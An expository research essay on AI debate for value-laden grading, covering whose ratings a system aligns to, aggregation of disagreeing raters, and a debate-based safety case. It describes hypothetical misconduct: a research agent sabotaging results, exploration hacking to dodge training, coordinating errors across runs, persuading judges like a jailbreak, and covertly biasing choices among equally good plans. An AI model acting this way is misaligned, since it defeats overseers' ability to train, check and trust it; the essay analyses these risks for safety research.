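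Kim and colleagues checked their judge by having another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore 800 revisions. It picked the same best critique out of four as the original judge for 89.5% of prompts. The two judges may still share a preference, such as for long or confident text. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* cites an earlier finding that language models' errors are more than 60% correlated. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists known biases of AI judges, including favouring longer answers and their own writing.

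The experiments on graded work differ in what they trained and how people checked the results:

| Study | Method | What was trained | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keramati and colleagues | Adversarial debate | Nothing | Raters' marks for school essays |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Discussion | Nothing | Comparisons of creative answers |
| Salimi and colleagues | Discussion among judges | The writer | Expert ratings of research ideas |
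| Kim and colleagues | Critique | The writer and the critic | Preferences on 50 writing tasks |
| Shao and colleagues | Critique | The author, verifier and meta-verifier | Expert marks for competition proofs |

No known study trains opposing debaters on a graded task and then checks the results against independent ratings. The closest evidence comes from mathematics with right-or-wrong answers, where Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept accuracy near its peak for longer. Essays may well be harder, because the untrained skeptic in the essay experiment already persuaded the judge to give marks that were too low, and training it to win would reward it for doing this more often.

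## What the system is aligned to when answers carry values

A test of debate on graded work has to compare the winning answers with independent ratings, and somebody has to decide what those ratings represent. Answers to a maths problem can be checked against an answer key, which stays the same whatever a debater persuades the judge to believe. But a rating may depend on who gives it, and the debate itself can change it.

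Suppose the education department considers a new plan for its school-meals study. A lottery picks 20 of 40 schools to start free meals this year, and researchers compare attendance there with attendance at the other 20. The official who judges the plan thinks it wrong to keep meals from hungry children for the sake of a study, and rates it 40 out of 100. Alice then points out that the department can afford to supply only 20 schools this year, so the lottery doesn't reduce the number of children who eat. The official raises her rating to 85, and anyone can check the budget to confirm that she had a good reason.

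Now suppose there is enough money for all 40 schools. Alice argues instead that the study will help far more children in later years than will miss meals this year, and the official again raises her score from 40 to 85. No document in the department can show whether the official was right to change her mind.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* measured judges' accuracy, how far their beliefs moved, and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The second lottery debate has no answer key, so the same experiment could have measured only how far the official's view moved. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* calls such questions a new class of problem for debate, because the truth is unavailable to the debaters as well as to the judge.

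A system trained on the official's ratings could be aligned to the rating she gives now, the rating she would give after hearing every relevant argument, or a value that doesn't depend on any judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues don't say whose ratings or utilities their proposed extension should use. Covariance and regret can be computed from any of the three, so the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

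### The rating the judge gives now

The official's present rating is the only one of the three that anyone can observe. The department can collect a thousand of these ratings, check how well a system predicts them and notice when the predictions get worse. Using them also leaves the decision with the person who has the authority to make it. If the official thinks the lottery is wrong and a system recommends it anyway because a wiser version of her would approve, the system is overruling her based on a guess. If she gives her rating before the debate, the debaters also can't have influenced it.

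Her first rating in the budget example rested on a mistake, so a system trained on it would learn to avoid a plan that she would want if she knew the facts. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe this as training on the supervisor's "immediate, superficial volition". They contrast it with her extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer.

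Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give several reasons why a person's direct answer to a question may be wrong. People answer quickly and mostly by rule of thumb, so their biases affect the result. They may also lack the necessary knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury was malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, are too big for one person to work through. A system trained on such answers can mislead people without intending to, because it may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

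Debate is also of little use to a developer who wants the official's present rating, since they could just ask her for it. A developer who lets her hear arguments before she gives the rating that counts has already moved towards the second target.

### The rating after every argument

Irving and Askell define alignment with a thought experiment. Someone points out the judge's biases in a way that helps her avoid them, gives her all the knowledge in the world and lets her think for as long as she likes. A system is aligned if it gives the answer she would then give. Philosophers call the state she reaches reflective equilibrium.

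The main attraction is that people already treat their own opinions this way. The official would be annoyed if an assistant knew about the budget and kept quiet because she had already given her rating. She wants it to serve the view she would hold once she knew, which is still judged by her own values but corrects her mistakes.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets a similar goal for amplified oversight, its term for using AI to help people supervise AI. The goal is for human feedback to be as good as it would be if the person understood all the reasons behind the system's output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Debate is the paper's main example. In one hypothetical case, a second AI picks out a few lines that may be flawed in a contract of several thousand pages. A person then decides whether those lines are a flaw, given what the people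 who asked for the contract wanted.

DeepMind's standard covers only the reasons the system had. If a fire has destroyed half the attendance records and no debater knows about it, a plan that relies on those records can meet the standard and still fail. This limit seems reasonable for judging alignment, because a system isn't misaligned for missing something it couldn't have known. The standard is also easier to meet than one that requires every relevant argument, since an opponent that is a copy of the system knows roughly what the system knows.

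A harder problem is that the final rating may not exist. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for humans. They quote Sugden, who denies that a person is a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing the official's errors won't necessarily uncover a settled set of preferences. Her rating after every argument could then depend on the order in which she heard them. She might end up at 70 if she first hears about fairness to the children in the study, and at 50 if she first hears about the benefits to later pupils.

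The department could test for this by giving similar groups of judges the same arguments in different orders. The target makes sense for that question if the groups' average ratings converge as the debate goes on, and probably doesn't if they stay 20 marks apart.

Real debates are also short, and the debaters choose which arguments the judge hears. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who will correct a bias once it is pointed out can reach better conclusions than she could alone, but one who likes having her prejudices confirmed may become more prejudiced. They suspect that debate makes judgements worse below some threshold of ability, and they don't know whether people are above it. The DeepMind researchers add that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to the AI. The debaters' own opinions may also affect the outcome,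 if models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold.

Researchers can still run partial tests when nobody knows the right rating, because they often know what the rating should not depend on. Irving and Askell cite an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who replied to real job adverts with about 5,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. White-sounding and African American-sounding names received significantly different response rates. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate and seeing whether the name matters less.

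The department could show officials the same plan under the names of two different universities, with and without a debate. If the debate narrows the gap between the two ratings, it has reduced at least one bias, but the test can't show whether the plan deserves 60 or 70.

### A value that does not depend on any judge

Part of the plan's value does not depend on the official's opinion. If the study reports that free meals raise attendance by 6% when the real effect is zero, it has failed, however long she reflected before approving it. People can also measure some qualities of a forecast or a computer program without asking anyone for a rating.

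This argument also applies to moral judgments. Thoughtful people have sincerely defended practices, such as slavery, that almost everyone now condemns. Someone who defines good as what a judge would approve of on reflection has to say that such a practice would have been good if its defenders had still approved of it after unlimited reflection, whereas someone who believes value is independent of judges can say that the defenders would have been wrong.

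Irving and Askell take no position on whether such a value exists, but point out that either way it is "not yet available as a target for AI training". Developers can train only on what they can measure, which for moral questions is somebody's judgement.

A compromise is to separate the facts from the weights. Suppose the value of a plan is

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where x₁ is the accuracy of the estimate, x₂ is the money saved and x₃ is the number of children who get meals this year. The x's are facts, so debaters can argue about them as they would about any other fact, and the department can eventually compare some of them with what happened. The w's say how much each one matters, and people have to choose them. This shrinks the value question from thousands of plans to three numbers. Irving and Askell warn that values and facts can't be cleanly separated, and the list of x's shows why.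 Somebody had to decide that children's embarrassment about claiming free meals wasn't on it.

For most graded work, the second target is the one debate could plausibly approach. Where measured outcomes exist, they should replace ratings. The present rating is still useful as a warning: if a debate moves the official's rating by 45 marks, someone should find out which argument caused the change.

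### A safety case that leaves out value judgements

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to base a safety claim on debate, and it avoids value questions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. Most of the work comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

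In their scenario, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human research and sends back something like a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate beforehand and continue the training while it is in use. The argument then needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
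2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during use.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The first claim requires ruling out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it, and nobody knows how to rule this out reliably. The second claim depends on good human judgement and, for the protocol they have in mind, on stability.

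Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased about such questions than about values. The exclusion matters most for the second claim, which requires defining a mistake. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of an imaginary procedure, M, which would develop every possible argument and counterargument and have human judges, or a model that simulates them, assess every line of debate.

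For a factual question, M is used to find the truth, and Buhl and colleagues have to argue that its outputs are mostly true. For a value question, M's output would be the rating judges would give after hearing every argument, and there would be no further fact to check it against. The second claim would then mean that the system usually agrees with what the judges would say at the end of an enormous debate. That assurance is still useful, but it is weaker than an assurance that the system is usually right.

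It is also hard to say what counts as a value judgement. One sample task from Buhl and colleagues asks which rule is "appropriate" for storing information in a piece of software, and a check on the finished paper might ask whether it is "informative". Both are matters of degree, and people could disagree about them. Buhl and colleagues presumably mean to exclude moral and political questions, not every judgement of quality.

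Two of the problems that Buhl and colleagues list for M are worse for graded answers. First, research taste and plans may be hard to defend step by step, because people learn some things only by seeing many examples. Second, a debater might define the same word differently in different parts of an argument. Alice could argue that her plan is good because it is cheap, meaning a version that covers ten schools, and because it is accurate, meaning a version that covers 40. A judge who sees only one part of the argument won't notice. Their protocol doesn't penalize this kind of inconsistency, though they hope that a later one will.

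### From an error rate to a loss

The fourth claim turns a statement about how often the system errs into one about how much harm it does. Buhl and colleagues mostly treat outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, but a footnote gives a version for degrees of harm. Over T decisions, the total regret is at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the delay before retraining. The first term is the loss while training catches up. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its contribution to the average loss eventually fades. The second term comes from mistakes that remain even in equilibrium, and it contributes up to ρε′ per decision for as long as the system runs.

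The first term can take a long time to shrink. Suppose ρ is 1, retraining happens every 100 decisions and ε′ is 1%. If we ignore the unknown constant factors, the first term averages 0.1 per decision after a million decisions, ten times as much as the second term. The two become equal only after 100 million decisions.

The second term shows why a low error rate is not enough. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases and loses one unit each time loses 0.01 units per case on average. A system that is wrong in only 0.01% of cases but loses 1,000 units each time loses 0.1 units per case. A developer who looked only at error rates would choose the second system, even though it does ten times as much damage.

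The safety case therefore needs a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little harm. The isolated data centre and regular resets are meant to keep ρ small. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it can. They think it plausible that people are better at spotting severe errors than trivial ones, which would lower the average loss.

Low stakes also mean that sabotage takes many bad actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and ruining a paper takes at least 30 bad actions. The agent would make about ten errors per run, and if they were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be less than one in a million. But an agent that planned ahead could make 30 errors in one run and none in the next two, and still average ten per run. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the argument fails if errors can build up across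 runs or if the agent can coordinate between them.

Graded answers need another term, which the following derivation adds. Almost every plan falls a little short of the best possible one, so counting every shortfall as an error would put the error rate near 100%. Suppose the department instead counts a plan as an error only if it is worth more than δ less than the best. If errors happen at a rate of at most ε and cost at most ρ each, then

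average loss ≤ (1 − ε)δ + ερ ≤ δ + ερ.

With values from 0 to 1, a tolerance δ of 0.05 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.06. Five-sixths of that comes from shortfalls too small to count as errors. The department can lower δ, but then more plans fall near the threshold, where the protocols with proven guarantees work worst.

Buhl and colleagues mention a similar gap in their scheme. A debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims may miss true but subtly misleading statements, or a framing that is worse than it could have been. They say other methods may be needed to catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

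### Whether philosophy can keep up

When UK AISI posted an edited version of the paper online, a commenter called Wei objected to its reliance on good human judgement. Debaters may lead the judge, by accident or on purpose, to questions unlike any people have considered. People deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is very slow and may be hard for an AI to learn. A judge who has to respond quickly will probably give a confused answer, and a clever debater might find strange questions that work on a person much as a jailbreak works on a chatbot.

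Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, broadly agreed. He proposed assuming that people are mostly right about the kinds of questions they normally face, and looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate goes too far beyond them. He acknowledged that this would not be competitive if too many important questions fell outside that range. He also suggested expressing part of a subject in formal rules, which people could check on familiar cases, so that later debates would depend less on human opinion.

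Wei doubted that anyone could become confident in such rules quickly. Decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction, both looked good at first and turned out to have flaws. He also thinks philosophy is path dependent, because people easily accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. His example is the split between analytic and continental philosophy. If that is right, a rating given after long reflection depends partly on which arguments happened to come first.

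The reply compared these theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works over a very wide range. Wei answered that an AI that used Newtonian physics for every physics question would be disastrous. The optimistic answer was that people can know roughly where a theory stops working before they have a better one. An AI that knows the better theory but can't convince anyone of it could still show that a question lies outside the old theory's range. People would then get no answer to that question, which limits how useful the AI can be. That limit is tolerable only if nobody needs the better theory to survive, as they might in a contest between several AIs.

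Another commenter distinguished truths that are hard to find from questions that have no true answer, and put ethics in the second group. In this commenter's view, people have to settle moral questions by deliberating, and choosing a bad way to deliberate could lose most of the value of the future. But the commenter considers that a separate problem from making debate work.

The separation is harder to maintain when debate produces scores. A judge can decline to say whether a strange claim is true, but scoring a plan for training requires assuming an answer to every value question that affects the score. Developers could leave unfamiliar value questions out of training, which would avoid rewarding confused answers but give the system no guidance on those questions. Wei's objection has less force for the school-meals lottery, because people have argued for decades about withholding a benefit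 for the sake of a trial.

### When raters disagree

So far we have assumed one judge, but Buhl and colleagues allow the human judgement in their safety case to be an average of several people's judgements or a sample from them. For factual questions the choice may not matter much. For values, either method can hide serious disagreement. If half the raters give the lottery plan 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the mean is 0.5. Picking a rater at random doesn't help, because the expected reward is still 0.5. Training would therefore treat a plan that half the raters consider outrageous the same as one that everyone considers mediocre.

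| Ratings | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 raters give 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 51 give 0.9 and 50 give 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50 give 0.9 and 51 give 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Averaging the ratings treats one person's gain as making up for another's loss, and a given rating as worth the same whoever gives it. The median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority objects, and if raters are split nearly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, one person changing sides can move it from one to the other. Taking the lowest rating lets any rater, even a careless one, veto an answer.

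People also use scales differently. Suppose one rater gives the staggered comparison 0.7 and the lottery 0.6, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The lottery has the higher mean, 0.75 to 0.45, because the second rater spreads her marks more widely. The department could stretch each rater's marks to run from 0 to 1, which would produce a tie, but stretching assumes that both raters care equally about the choice. We can't tell from the second rater's marks whether she thinks the decision matters a great deal or just likes using the whole scale.

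A rater who is generous to every plan does harm only if each plan goes to a different rater, because then only the plan she happens to rate benefits from her generosity.

Raters can compare plans in pairs instead of scoring them, but if they disagree, their majority preferences can be circular, and no set of scores fits a circular result. Suppose three raters rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

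More raters help if the disagreement comes from mistakes. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge when the judges are fairly good, and less accurate when they are fairly bad. When people disagree about values, there may be no right answer for the majority to find, and a larger vote only measures more precisely how many people hold each view.

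A debate can help tell the two cases apart. If the official and her colleagues disagree because some of them don't know about the budget, their ratings should move closer together once they hear about it. If the gap remains after they agree on the facts, it probably reflects their values. A smaller gap doesn't prove they learned something, because the same misleading argument may have persuaded them all.

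The department could also keep separate scores. Irving and Askell cite research by Graham and colleagues suggesting that people with different politics give different weights to the same moral considerations. So two officials might agree that the lottery deserves 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for fairness, and disagree only about how much fairness matters. Debaters could argue about the two scores, and elected politicians could set the weights. This works only if the overall value divides into parts, and somebody still has to fix the weights because training needs a single reward. Alternatively, developers could train the system to take the weights as an input and propose a different plan for each set.

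Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to survive even unlimited reflection. They would call a system aligned if it recognises such a disagreement and then chooses something reasonable on either view, or hands the question back to people. They think a system facing a possibly catastrophic decision can usually wait, unlike a driver whose brakes fail and who has to swerve. They admit that waiting may not be the best choice. For the education department, a year's delay would also mean a year without knowing whether the meals work.

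### Many answers of nearly equal value

Even a utility that everyone accepts can leave most of a decision open. Suppose the department drops the lottery and lets the AI choose which 20 of the 40 schools start first. There are about 138 billion ways to do this, and a great many would produce an equally good study. A system could put schools in one politician's district first every time and still have almost zero regret. The judge would have no reason to mark it down, because each plan is as good as she thinks.

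Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, found that debate can reach a correct verdict without determining which arguments a debater uses, so a debater can choose among many near-optimal arguments for their effects beyond the verdict.

The department could require every district to have the same share of early schools. That would stop this abuse, but billions of choices would remain, and the system might have a preference among those too. Going back to the lottery works better because the system can't exploit a choice it doesn't make.

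The department can hold a lottery among schools because it can list them, but nobody can list all the equally good ways to write a report. For written work, the department would have to look for patterns across many decisions. A single report that flatters a supplier is not evidence of bias. But if half of the equally good reports would flatter the supplier, an impartial system would produce 20 flattering reports in a row only about one time in a million.
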